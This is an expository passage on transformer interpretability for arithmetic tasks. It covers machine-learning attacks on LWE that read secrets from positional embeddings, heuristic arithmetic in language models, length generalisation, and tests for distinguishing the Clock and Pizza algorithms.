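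Some attacks train a transformer to predict b from a. According to *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026), the network only has to predict better than chance, because an attacker can then compare its predictions for related lists. In the example above, raising the first entry of a by 8 does not change a · s, because the first entry of the secret is 0. Raising the second entry by 8 shifts the result by 8. Even rough predictions can reveal this difference if the attacker makes enough comparisons.

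Saxena and Lauter, in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?*, looked for the secret inside such networks. The networks almost never predicted *b* exactly, but their positional embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that mark each place in the input, contained the secret. This is a natural place for it, since the secret determines which entries of *a* affect *b*. When Saxena and Lauter added an L1 penalty to the positional embeddings during training, they could read the secret directly from the embeddings, without the usual computationally intensive comparisons.

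Before this result, *NoMod* (2025) had argued that transformers can approximate modular arithmetic but that their weights do not directly correspond to the secret. It used linear regression instead, because each coefficient estimates one entry of the secret. The L1 penalty gives a transformer some of the same transparency, but does so by changing how the network learns.

An attacker can recover the exact secret even though the network approximates the arithmetic poorly. The secrets in this work are binary and sparse, so the attacker only has to decide whether each entry is 0 or 1, and a weak signal can be enough. Exact accuracy is also a strict measure, because the random error makes b partly unpredictable and a near miss counts as a failure. The attacks are still limited by how well the network learns the modular calculation. Previous attacks failed when the hardest part of the secret had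 more than three nonzero entries. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* raised that limit to eight by using larger training sets and repeated examples.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, an ICLR 2025 paper, found that several language models do basic arithmetic without relying on one general rule. Many of the neurons they use implemented simple heuristics, such as activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and then promoting matching answers. Combining these heuristics in no particular order explained most of the models' accuracy, and they were already the main source of accuracy early in training. This is much stronger evidence for a "bag of heuristics" than anything found in networks for modular addition, whose neurons share a single formula.

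### Is generalising to longer inputs a fair test?

Huang and colleagues see their results as support for the RASP length generalisation conjecture. According to this conjecture, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. Success on longer inputs is good evidence of a general rule, because a lookup table has no entries for them and heuristics for particular lengths will usually fail.

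This test does not apply to modular addition with a fixed modulus, because all p² pairs have the same length. A network trained modulo 113 has not learned an embedding for the number 113, so its failure on a larger number would not be evidence about its method.

One could extend addition modulo p from two numbers to a list. The simplest case is parity, which means adding a string of zeros and ones modulo 2. The best network that Huang and colleagues trained on parity was 93.9% accurate on the lengths used in training but only 63.2% accurate on the longest strings, where guessing gets about half right. On another task, deciding whether the difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones is divisible by 3, the best network got every prediction right for 68.1% of strings within the training lengths and 2.3% of the longest ones. Small transformers can therefore add two numbers modulo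 p perfectly and still fail to learn a version that extends to long lists. The tasks differ, though, because a long list requires many additions rather than one.

Failure on longer inputs can also come from how a network keeps track of positions. Huang and colleagues' best network for adding binary numbers got only half of the sums right within the training lengths and none of the longest ones. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can add extremely long decimal numbers if related digits share position labels. Transformers trained with these labels developed attention patterns like those in the proof. Quirke and colleagues' networks work with one fixed number of digits, but there is good evidence that they follow a discrete carry procedure. A network can therefore follow a rule on inputs of the length it was trained on without being able to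 extend it to longer ones.

Program length would not be a good test for modular addition either. A one-layer transformer with four heads translates into 56 lines of D-RASP before any pruning, whatever it has learned. An elementwise operation in D-RASP can be any function. If attention averages the tokens for a and b, the result identifies the pair, so one such operation could contain the entire addition table. The Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm and a lookup table could therefore all produce equally short programs.

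The step test that Quirke and colleagues applied to carries would be more informative, because it doesn't require longer inputs or a short program. A researcher could gradually change a network's activations from those for one remainder to those for another and watch the logits. The logits should stay nearly constant and then jump if the network stores remainders as discrete states, but change smoothly if it adds up waves, as in the Clock and Pizza accounts.
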